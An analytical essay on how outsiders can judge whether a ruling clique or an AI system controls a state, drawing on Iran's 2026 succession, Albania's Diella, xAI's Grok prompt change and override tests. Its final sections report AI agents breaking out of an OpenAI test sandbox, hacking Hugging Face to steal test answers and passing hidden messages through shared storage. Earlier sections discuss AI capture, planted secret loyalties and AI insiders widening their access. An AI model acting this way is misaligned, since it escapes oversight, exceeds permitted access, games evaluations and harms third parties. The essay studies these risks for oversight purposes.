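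If one AI system carried all of a president's calls, an observer would learn less from his telephones going dead, since either the system or its operators could have cut him off. She would learn more from seeing the lines restored. The 1991 coup plotters could reconnect Gorbachev within hours of deciding to, as one would expect if people had cut the line.

### Iran in 2026

Iran is the best current example of a country where outsiders cannot measure the ruler's power. The contest for power there is among people, and none of the competing accounts involves an AI system that makes decisions.

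On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and wounded his son Mojtaba. A body of clerics chose Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that Mojtaba missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and did not send even a written message. In late August, six months after the strikes, Iranians still had not seen or heard him, according to Hafezi and McDowall (2026) in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*. He communicates in writing or through aides.

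Many analysts think that the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, now rule in Khamenei's name. The political scientist Saeid Golkar argued this in a March article in American Purpose. In wartime, he wrote, power goes to people who can communicate, coordinate and stay hidden, and in Iran those are the Guards' commanders, who have the weapons and the secure networks. He also asked who had written the new leader's first message, which a television presenter read out. In April, i24NEWS's *IRGC consolidates decision-making power while new supreme leader takes back seat* relayed a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the leadership's deliberations said that the Guards and the Supreme National Security Council made the decisions and Khamenei endorsed them. A Pakistani official complained in the same report that Tehran sometimes took two or three days to reply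 and seemed to have no single decision-maker.

Later accounts agree. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, reports that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures think the Guards may dominate key decisions. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul* summarises a November analysis by Reinhard Schulze, a German scholar of Islam, who names six men as the real leaders. Schulze concedes that nobody can verify whether Khamenei makes decisions himself.

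The opposite case rests mostly on events in August. In *Tehran Games*, a December article, the International Crisis Group analyst Azizi (2026) sees Khamenei consolidating power. His main evidence is that Khamenei chose Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, to run the security council. Regnum's *«Условия для триумфа»*, a Russian account, describes a wider reshuffle of the army, the Guards and the council. Rezaei's predecessor had become close to President Masoud Pezeshkian, who resisted the change but gave way after a seven-hour audience with Khamenei. If that account is accurate, Khamenei imposed his will on the president, though not on the Guards.

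Iran International's July report *OPEC+ to raise oil output again as prices retreat* suggests that neither side is right. It describes rival networks of commanders, clerics and politicians that Ali Khamenei had kept in check. In this account, no single group has captured the state. The networks are now competing to set its direction and to take credit for the diplomatic opening to Washington, which many of them had opposed days earlier.

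| Evidence | If the Guards rule | If Khamenei rules |
|---|---|---|
| He never appears or speaks in public | He is too badly hurt to govern, or they keep him silent | He is hiding from the people who killed his father |
| Written orders and messages carry his name | His aides write them | He writes or approves them |
| Rezaei took over the security council in August | The Guards promoted one of their own | Khamenei installed a man he trusts |
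| The president reports long meetings but also difficulty in reaching him | The Guards decide who gets in | Security slows access, but he still sees the president |
| Policy towards Washington stays hard | The Guards prefer it | He prefers it too |

The last row is the main obstacle. Newsbomb's *Το πολιτικό «Game of Thrones» του Ιράν* quotes the political scientist Sina Azodi, who has no doubt that Khamenei and the Guards' leaders agree on continuing to resist the United States. If they want the same things, an observer cannot tell from Iran's policies which of them is deciding.

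The witnesses are not much help either. According to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei*, Pezeshkian said on 21 July that his contacts with the leader were increasing daily, but in early August he said communication was "very difficult at the moment". In September he told an American broadcaster that he had met Khamenei twice and that Khamenei was completely healthy. American officials had been fairly confident of Khamenei's involvement since June, when President Trump called him "involved, absolutely", according to Stephen N R's *Iran's invisible leader*. But Secretary of State Rubio acknowledged that every communication had come in writing or through intermediaries.

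Attempts to prove that Khamenei is alive and in charge have made matters worse. On 22 November, media close to the Guards released footage of the March meeting that elected him. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, counts about 30 clerics in it, although the official account has 59 present. Because three of the men on the platform barely move, he also asks whether the video was AI-generated. He is a hostile commentator, and a few seconds of film need not show the whole room. He also reports a cleric's claim that the security council forbade the release of footage of Khamenei at his wife's and father's burials. If that is true, the council controls part of the access to him.

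The accounts are also less independent than they look. The Middle East Forum was the first to publish Golkar's article and also published Azarmehr's, and several outlets repeat the same Reuters reporting from April. Azizi, Regnum and Newsbomb all rely on the August appointments. On this evidence, the Guards' commanders almost certainly have more say than they had under Ali Khamenei, but outsiders cannot tell whether his son could overrule them.

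A serious disagreement between Mojtaba Khamenei and the Guards would help to settle whether they rule through him. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows* notes that, under Article 176 of the constitution, the security council's decisions take effect only after the leader confirms them. The theory that the Guards rule through him would look much weaker if he publicly refused to confirm a decision they wanted and the refusal held, or if he dismissed their commander and the commander left. If the Guards ignored the refusal or the dismissal, the theory would look much stronger.

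A test of who rules Iran may be approaching. President Pezeshkian said on 9 November that Khamenei had told officials to seek a negotiated settlement with Washington. On 30 November Rezaei, in his Guards uniform, told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. The two statements are compatible, because hard terms can be an opening bid. But if Iran signed an agreement that the Guards had openly rejected, and the Guards obeyed it, they would look much less like the real rulers. That still wouldn't show that Khamenei was in charge, because the president's camp might have used his name without his approval.

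Bismarck's rule suggests also checking whether anyone from outside the Guards has met Khamenei without a Guards officer present. A foreign envoy or a doctor who had would be a better witness than a president whose own position depends on the answer. Officials have also begun to discuss in public whether the leader's word is final. Iran International's *The end of one-man rule* quotes a vice president who said there would be no need for a parliament or a security council if officials carried out every opinion of the leader without question. He is mainly a presidential adviser, so his remark is weak evidence about practice. A documented case of officials reviewing and rejecting an order from Khamenei would be far stronger.

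### What outsiders can learn about access to the machines

Access to an AI system also comes in several forms, which different people may hold. Credentials let someone instruct the system, change its settings or retrain it. Stop authority is the right to order a shutdown. Custody is physical control of the data centre, including its power supply and chips. In our example, a decree gives the president stop authority, the directorate has the credentials, and an army battalion guards the data centre.

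Even in open societies, outsiders know little about who has access to internal AI systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study AI systems that companies use only inside their own organisations, and acknowledge a significant gap in public information about them. They recommend written rules that set levels of access to the most capable systems according to need. They also point out that AI systems, as well as employees, can have privileged access to an internal system. An observer who obtains a list of authorised users should find out how many of them are people.

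Autocracies publish less than companies do, but they leave some evidence. The decree that set up the directorate probably specifies which official may suspend the system, and appointment notices show who holds that post. Both describe formal authority and may be years out of date.

Procurement records are harder to falsify because suppliers need real addresses. Engineers often use tamper-resistant devices to store the cryptographic keys used to approve new software. If the directorate orders several of these devices for delivery to a general's headquarters, the general may now have a say in updates. If it buys generators and chips for a second site, soldiers may no longer be able to stop the system by cutting power to the first. Either purchase could also have an ordinary explanation, such as a flood in the server room.

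Changed approval rules are more informative, and they leak easily because officials need to know about them in order to follow them. Suppose that restoring an older version of the system takes approval from any *k* of *n* key-holders. A group that holds *m* keys can restore it without help from anyone else if

$$m \ge k$$

and can prevent everyone else from restoring it if

$$m \ge n-k+1$$

With five key-holders and three required approvals, the head of the directorate and his two generals can both block a restoration and carry one out. If a circular raises the requirement to four, two keys are enough to block a restoration, but the three men can no longer carry one out by themselves. A clique that wanted to keep a working override would be foolish to make this change unless it had a fourth member. The change would make more sense if its purpose was to keep the system as it is, although organisations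 also tighten such rules after a security breach.

Leaks from staff can supply some of the missing evidence. A leaked access list shows who is supposed to be able to change the system. An engineer's account of trying and failing to change it is stronger evidence, provided she was in a position to know why she failed. Engineers often see only their own part of a system, and whoever holds power could stage a leak. Observers can compare such accounts with dismissals of people who had access and with digital traces of the system's activity.

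### The override test

Because no document shows whether an override works, an observer has to find an occasion when someone tried to stop the system, change it or reverse one of its decisions, and see what happened next.

If operators have captured the state, a small group should be able to overrule the system when it does something they dislike, but if the AI has captured it, every such attempt should fail, including attempts by the people named in the decree.

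Formal access is weak evidence because it looks much the same whether the operators or the AI have taken power. Neither needs to repeal the decree that gives the president authority to stop the system, just as the plotters against Gorbachev didn't need to strip him of his title before cutting his telephones. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the head of the directorate is on the list of authorised users if the operators have captured the state, and a 90 percent chance if the AI has. The likelihood ratio is under 1.1, so finding him on the list should hardly change her mind.

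A successful reversal is different, because capture by AI rules it out by definition. Suppose the analyst expects to see a clear reversal in 40 percent of months under capture by operators and in 4 percent under capture by AI. These figures are also invented, and the second is above zero because she might misread a routine correction or the system might give way on something that does not affect its control. One reversal has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the operators, which raises her probability of capture by operators from 50 percent to about 91 percent. A month without one has a ratio of 60 to 96, or about 0.6, and lowers that probability only from 50 percent to about 38 percent, because operators with an obedient system seldom need to overrule it.

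The governor is still in his cell four months after the president decreed his release. In June one of the generals decides that the governor would be useful to him and orders the release, and the governor is home by evening. This is good evidence that the general can override the system and the president cannot. The evidence would be stronger if the system had been blocking the release, for example by sending the governor back to prison each time a warden let him out.

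The operator has to give the order before the system acts. Otherwise, an operator who had lost control but wanted to look powerful could wait for the system to act and then claim that he had told it to. The effect also has to be visible somewhere the system does not report on. If the system keeps the prison register, an entry listing the governor as free is weak evidence, but his neighbours can see whether he has come home. Finally, the reversal has to last. The engineers who tried to restore last year's version did change something, but the changes did not hold.

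A foreign government can test whether the operators still control the system without waiting for a suitable dispute. Its ambassador could ask the head of the directorate, in person and away from any device, to open a particular checkpoint at three o'clock on Tuesday. He can do this easily if he has a working override. If the checkpoint stays shut, he may have lost control or may simply not want to help her, so she should ask for something he would like to grant. Even if the checkpoint opens, he may not be in control. A system that learned of the request might open it itself, because an ambassador who believes the operators are in control is no threat to it.

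Failed attempts need more careful interpretation than successful ones. The president's failure to free the governor fits every kind of capture, and a junior engineer who cannot restore the old version may just lack permission. To make a case for capture by AI, an observer needs to show that the people most likely to succeed failed on matters they care about. If the system froze the directorate head's bank accounts and he could not unfreeze them for a month, that would be hard to explain if he were in charge, and harder still if the generals could not help him either.

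Even then, the system's secret loyalty to one man could explain the pattern. He would still have a working override, but might not need to use it for years. Another check is who physically controls the sites, because cutting the power requires no credentials. If soldiers can shut down every site, somebody still has an override. Officers may be unwilling to use it because doing so might also shut down the police, the borders and the banks, but their reluctance would not mean that the override had failed.

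A successful reversal does not rule out mixed capture, because the general may have freed the governor on the system's advice. If the system advised against the release and the general freed him anyway, the general was able to refuse its advice on at least that occasion.

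## How the operators behave and what they gain

A general who can free a prisoner against the system's advice has power, but outsiders will rarely see a test that clear. They are more likely to see the operators buy land, send their children abroad, quarrel, and sometimes talk to foreigners.

Suppose that on a Thursday the system closes a busy border crossing. If the head of the directorate ordered this, he has known since Monday, and his brother's haulage firm has already moved its lorries to another road. If nobody ordered it, he finds out when a customs officer rings him. He tries to reopen the crossing and fails. He tells one ministry it is a drill and another that it is maintenance, and by evening his staff are sending paper passes to the border by motorcycle.

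| Conduct | If the operators rule | If they have lost control | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They prepare before a decision takes effect | They react afterwards | Land and company registers, shipping records |
| Explanations | They agree on one account beforehand | Their accounts conflict and keep changing | Official statements, leaked memos |
| Quarrels | They fight over money, posts and the succession | They fight over whom to blame and whether to tell anyone | Appointments, leaks |
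| Working habits | They work through the system | They work around it, with paper orders and couriers | Procurement notices, former staff |
| Families | Relatives get contracts and exemptions | Relatives leave, and the operators try to follow | Asset records, visas, school enrolments |
| Dealings with foreigners | They offer things that the state can deliver | They ask for asylum or technical help | Diplomats, defectors |

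These predictions come from reasoning, and most of the signs have innocent explanations. In 2013 the newspaper Izvestia reported that the Russian service that guards the Kremlin's communications was buying typewriters. The service feared foreign spies after Edward Snowden's disclosures and had not lost control of its computers. Members of a ruling clique may also contradict one another because they are feuding. But they usually argue about whether a decision was wise if they made it together, and may disagree even about what happened if they didn't.

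Evidence about travel needs similar care. Powerful people in many autocracies keep money and children abroad as insurance, so a daughter at a Swiss school is weak evidence of who rules. A man who rules a country gives up a great deal by leaving it, so if the head of the directorate himself tries to leave, that is better evidence that he doesn't rule. Junior engineers might leave under any of the explanations.

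### Profiting from decisions in advance

Of all these signs, foreknowledge is the easiest to test with public records. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in an ordinary month that a directorate family trades land in any given district. The system then makes six surprise decisions that change land values in six districts, and in five of them a directorate family had traded during the month before. If the districts are independent, the probability of at least five such trades by chance is

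$$6 \times 0.1^5 \times 0.9 + 0.1^6 \approx 0.000055$$

or about one in 18,000. An analyst who found this pattern by searching through hundreds of decisions should trust it much less. She would do better to fix her list of decisions before opening the land register.

Even if she rules out luck, the traders may have known about the decisions without controlling them. Engineers who can read the system's queue of pending orders, for example, could trade on decisions they did not make and cannot stop. The trades would be stronger evidence of control if a family bought land in May and a leaked log showed that the system first proposed the new road in June. If only one colonel's relatives trade well, and his colleagues' relatives are as surprised as everyone else, he may have planted a secret loyalty to himself in the system.

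### What personnel security can contribute

Employers have long had to work out which trusted people are abusing their access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply that experience to AI. They define an insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust and may harm it by doing so, and argue that this definition also covers AI systems. Both human and AI insiders vary in whether they act deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn harmful, and how much access they have.

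Growing access is a useful warning sign in AI systems as well as in people. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, and some seek more. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise. Monitoring software that flags unusual behaviour on a network could flag both human and AI insiders. But using it requires access to the network, which a foreign observer rarely has.

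The checks that an outsider could make on people are hard to apply to AI systems. Vetting officers look for large debts, suspicious travel and criminal associates, and Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent of these for AI systems. The nearest they can offer are a system's training data and the values its developers gave it afterwards. An outsider can use bank accounts and flights to build a case against the operators but has no matching records for the system, so if she investigates only what she can see, she will tend to find human culprits.

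Finding nothing suspicious in an operator's past is also weak evidence that they are safe, because most known harmful human insiders became harmful after they joined. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk from both humans and AI flimsy.

### Diella and the agency that built it

In January 2025 Albania launched Diella, a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services. That September Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). AKSHI's managers are therefore Diella's operators.

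In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Tirana Times (2025) reported that eight people in all faced measures and that prosecutors suspected the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated tenders. Prosecutors were then examining 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining government servers, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 they had investigated 19, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices, and used threats and violence against competitors.

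Outsiders could see much of the money. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Seizes €40 Million in Assets in Expanding AKSHI Investigation* reports at least 52 seized assets belonging to six people, including 29 properties of one businessman. An appeal court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had requested. Tirana Times notes that companies with AKSHI contracts tend to have very high net profits relative to revenue, which a reporter can calculate from their accounts. French police noticed another businessman in July 2026, when he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Prosecutors say French investigators then traced a chateau, two apartments and more than €2 million in bank deposits.

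The central accusations remain unproven. Anliker, writing for a Zurich newspaper, refers to an indictment, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged several people but indicted no one. A former deputy prime minister has accused one of the businessmen of coordinating criminal groups for Rama. Tirana Times stresses that the case has not established this.

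Nothing published so far implicates Diella. IntelliNews reports that its development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. Diella may have had little opportunity for wrongdoing. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development, and its managers had only just drafted the technical specifications. Rama has said that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

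Rama still governs, so the case bears little resemblance to the capture of a ruler. If the charges are true, the officials stole from the state without taking it over. The case is useful mainly as a warning that operators' gains are weak evidence of who holds power. Managers who control a large technology budget can get rich while the ruler keeps all his power. They could also get rich if an AI had taken power, because the system would still need servers and somebody would still award the maintenance contracts. An analyst might put the chance of unexplained wealth among our president's operators at 70 percent if the operators rule, 50 percent if the president does and 40 percent if the AI does. If she started at even odds between the operators and the AI, finding the wealth would raise her estimate for the operators to only about 64 percent under those invented figures.

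Profits that depend on the system's decisions are stronger evidence that the ruler has lost power than kickbacks on server maintenance are. Such kickbacks could not explain, for example, a system that keeps freezing the bank accounts of one general's business rivals while his cousin keeps buying their companies.

Albania also has prosecutors who can raid a government agency, and an opposition and reporters who publish what they find. Our president's country has none of these, so observers there would depend more on foreign property registers and on people who leave.

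### Testimony and blame

Albanians have already argued about whom to blame if Diella makes a mistake. Opposition politicians asked whether the police would arrest the programmer, Digi24 reports. Tirana Times says a presidential decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, but according to ABC Color, nobody named a particular person as legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

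Such gaps are convenient for operators. If the three men at the directorate ever stand trial for what they did in February, their best defence will be that the machine did it. A regime, by contrast, usually prefers to blame a rogue employee, because it can then claim that the system is sound and that somebody is still in charge of it. Operators who have lost control may also prefer to blame a rogue employee while they live under a government that punishes whoever reports a fault.

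Testimony deserves more weight when it could hurt the person who gives it. An engineer still in her job who tells a diplomat that she cannot stop the system is risking her life. If she says the same thing in an asylum interview, it may help her case, so the statement alone is weaker evidence, though it could still be true.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows how hard it can be to judge whether a claim is true from the motives of the person making it. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The government then led United Nations inspectors to a huge store of weapons documents on a chicken farm and said that Kamel had hidden them there without its knowledge. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Both Kamel and the government had obvious reasons to lie, but the documents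 were still useful, and American-led investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile years earlier. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up.

Neither man's motive settled whether he was right. Asking for details that someone can check helps more. An engineer who says she tried in March to restore last year's version of the system should know the date and the hour. If shopkeepers remember card payments in the capital failing for eleven minutes that night, her story becomes more credible. A second engineer who tells the same story adds much less if the two have been sharing a flat in exile. Whoever holds power can also send a false defector, so an account that contains only what newspapers have already printed deserves suspicion.

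### xAI's unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Users who asked about baseball or a television service got paragraphs about attacks on white farmers.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this broke its policies and that whoever did it had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on who could alter them, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. It did not name the person.

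Outsiders had thousands of public replies as evidence. They started suddenly, kept to one topic and soon stopped, which fits a changed instruction much better than a model that had slowly developed its own aims. Some replies also contained the claim that xAI had told Grok to raise the subject, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a false account of its instructions.

The replies could not show who had made the change or whether a superior had approved it. Musk had often posted about violence against white South Africans, so an employee might have made the change on his orders, to please him without being asked, or to embarrass him. Nobody outside the company had the evidence to tell which was true. xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised doesn't help much, because a company would probably say that in all three cases.

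xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and a co-founder blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. In July, when Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. The company gave three explanations in six months, and each put the blame on something other than management or the model. They may all be true. Testing them would require logs of who changed what and an auditor not employed by xAI. The published prompts help only if they are the ones the company runs.

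Grok governed nobody, and xAI corrected the prompt within about a day, so the incident involved no capture. But it shows that one person with the right access can redirect a system that addresses millions of people, and that the public may never learn who did it. If our president's system put a whole village on an arrest list one night, the directorate might well publish a similar statement by the next evening.

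### Operators who no longer check

Under mixed capture, most of this evidence would point to the wrong people. The head of the directorate would know decisions in advance because he signs them. His family would prosper, he would quarrel with the generals about money, and he would keep his promises to ambassadors. If asked who runs the country, he would sincerely say that he does. The only thing missing would be a serious attempt to check the advice he acts on.

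*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI system could persuade people in this way. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

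The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, the AI and professional fundraisers competed to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

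The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from how quickly and how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. This matters for anyone who takes a machine's advice, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants could hardly tell them apart.

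The conditions in these studies were far from those of a general consulting an AI. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, mostly about policies they had no power over. The researchers had told the AI to persuade them, whereas an advisory system might have no such instruction. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

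But the general reads a briefing every morning, so the effect has little time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues expect real consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI. The general also asked for the advice, and he may have seen it prove right for years.

That history of good advice is itself a danger, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reviewed existing research and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, open-source intelligence and human-rights investigation about how to detect AI systems outside human control. Several strands of their work suggested that oversight weakens as AI agents prove useful: operators read outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement, and they say nobody has tested their framework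 on a confirmed case. They recommend watching how people respond to an agent as well as what it does.

An outsider can sometimes estimate how much checking goes on. If the gazette prints 900 orders a day over the signatures of three men who work eight hours each, an order gets about a minute and a half. A leaked approval log would be better. Suppose that two recommendations in a hundred are bad and that a careful reader would catch half of them. He would then reject about one in a hundred, and the chance that he would approve 600 in a row is

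$$0.99^{600} \approx 0.0024$$

or about one in 400. A log with 600 approvals and no rejections suggests that nobody is reading closely, unless the advice is much better than the analyst assumed.

Officials in human governments also leave paperwork unread, and a clique that sets its own aims can leave the details to software without losing anything. Capture is mixed only if the system's advice shapes what the operators want or settles the large decisions. The best way to check is to compare members of the clique who get different advice. Suppose one general takes the system's morning briefing, while another dislikes screens and relies on a staff of colonels. In February both wanted trade with the northern neighbour because both made money from it. By September the first general wants the border closed, even though he would lose a lot of money, and the only reasons he can give come from the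 system's threat reports. The threat may be real, and the colonels may have missed it. But if the first general has never asked anyone outside the directorate to check those reports, he may be following the system while believing that he commands it.

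## What the systems' own activity reveals about who directs them

The general who wants the border closed has only the system's threat reports as evidence. He cannot tell whether the system produced them unprompted or a colleague told it to frighten him. Outsiders know even less about what the operators tell the system. But its activity sometimes leaves traces outside the directorate, in the orders it issues, the targets it picks and the other computers it accesses.

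Suppose that at ten past three one morning the system puts all 412 adults in a mountain village on an arrest list. The police had been looking for one smuggler there. The ambassador asks her staff who did it. The police and the border service use separate copies of the system, so her staff have to find out which copy produced the list, who put that copy to work on arrests, and whether anyone told it to arrest the whole village.

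### Three levels of attribution

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that separates three questions about a cyberattack carried out by a state's AI system: whose system acted (technical attribution), who deployed it (operational attribution), and who commanded the deployment (command attribution). Answering one does not settle the others.

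Technical, operational and command attribution each need different evidence. For technical attribution, several independent forensic markers should point to the same state, because traffic from a government network is usually not enough by itself. Operational attribution needs a record of which unit or commander configured the system and switched it on. Command attribution requires evidence that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

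Malik and colleagues apply the framework to three operations. There is strong technical evidence that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but no record of who authorised its use has surfaced. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, malicious software that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Part of the evidence was code that matched earlier Russian operations, but nobody has documented who authorised NotPetya to spread beyond Ukraine. In Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure, even the technical evidence is weak, because the intruders mostly used tools already on their victims' machines. Such methods do not require AI, although Malik and colleagues call the campaign AI-driven. None of the three operations involved a system that chose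 its own ends.

To find out who directs the system, the ambassador can ask whether the arrest list would have been different if some particular person had wanted it to be. This is more useful here than command attribution, which is a test of legal responsibility. A court might hold the head of the directorate responsible for the 412 arrests because he should have foreseen them, even if he was asleep at the time, did not want them and cannot reverse them. Courts also differ on how much a commander must have known. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that awareness of some risk is not enough, while the statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader standard for military commanders.

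Anyone judging who directs a system should also allow for systems that act too fast for people to stop them partway through. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) says that defensive cyber systems are often designed without a real-time override because they need speed to be useful. Such a system may be under firm human control again an hour later.

### What experts expect of an AI acting alone

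Three of the 14 experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed discussed how to tell an autonomous AI from one that a human directs. They were a cybersecurity practitioner, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher.

All three distrusted timing as evidence. An AI can work through the night, but human attackers learned long ago to vary their timing, and a capable AI could do the same. The safety researcher thought an AI might not need to disguise its timing, since an agent that splits a large job into ordinary steps may work at a human pace anyway.

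They gave a more mixed verdict on whether an intruder's decisions reveal who is directing it. In any single step, they expected almost no difference between an autonomous AI and one under human direction. Over a whole operation, an autonomous AI might stand out by doing everything itself, whereas human attackers often buy stolen passwords or work with other groups. It might also do something no sensible criminal would. The safety researcher recalled an AI that tried to submit made-up research to an open-source project.

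The experts considered output the most reliable guide and named two signs in particular. The first is doing far more than the task requires. The practitioner gave the example of disguising a program, where a human would change only the few parts that matter but an AI might rewrite all of it. The second is using great skill for a trivial end, such as attacking a target that hardly anyone would want with methods worthy of a state's best hackers.

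Excessive thoroughness seems less useful for telling who directs a system than the experts suggest. It helps to separate a machine's work from work done by hand, but an AI may also rewrite an entire program because a person told it to disguise the program. The 412 names could come from a system with no human instructions, or from a colonel's request for everyone who had ever phoned the smuggler. Some regimes also punish whole villages on purpose. A mismatch between skill and purpose is better evidence, because a person who directs an AI usually chooses the purpose. The observer must still recognise the purpose, and one expert warned that an AI's aims might be too alien for anyone to look for their effects.

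Another interviewee, a software engineer who builds AI products, rejected this approach. Agents increasingly use the same devices, accounts and channels as people, so the engineer argued that "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them" and that defenders should watch for harmful activity and treat agents like human intruders. Hardly any data exist to settle this disagreement. Security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping it, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* lists timing data on AI-run and human-run attacks among the data researchers still need.

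When Bollinger and colleagues published on 23 June 2026, they had no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI to check these ratings against, but one began 16 days later.

### What Hugging Face could tell from outside

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described a break-in that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had detected and contained the intrusion itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face had not determined which model powered the agents, or whether it was a company's hosted model or one that anyone can download and run.

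The victim knew within days that an AI had done the work, but didn't know whose AI it was. A reader of the disclosure could reasonably have imagined that a criminal gang was using a very good agent.

The attack supports the experts' doubts about timing. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a security company, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in a campaign of roughly 108 hours. One person could not carry out the average of 163 actions an hour by hand, but could easily do so with a program. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the intruders spent two days on reconnaissance, went quiet for a day and finished with a day of intense activity, a schedule that a human crew might also have kept.

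The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a closed environment at OpenAI. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, broke into another company, and took three partial sets of answers to a different test. The mismatch between their skill and their purpose was obvious only to someone who knew about the test they were taking. On 16 July, an outsider could have suspected that a rival AI developer wanted the answers for its own models, an ordinary human motive.

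The agents were also thorough. The security company collected working material that they had left in public repositories. The collection covers less than nine hours of the campaign and includes dozens of families of tools. But the agents were not reckless in every respect. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

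Hugging Face quickly recognised that it was dealing with an AI, so the engineer who called technical distinctions futile was too pessimistic on that point. The engineer was closer to right about the difficulty of telling who was directing the AI. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from another machine they had used, which few victims can count on being able to do.

### What only OpenAI's records showed

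OpenAI identified the agents as its own. It published its first account of the incident on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. If the agents had belonged to a hostile intelligence service, nobody would have contacted Hugging Face, which might still not know whose they were.

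OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The activity went back to early May, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). Agents that got stuck on tests began looking for answers online, then found a way to leave one another messages in shared storage. Some of the tests were accidentally impossible, including one where staff had forgotten to upload a file that the agent needed.

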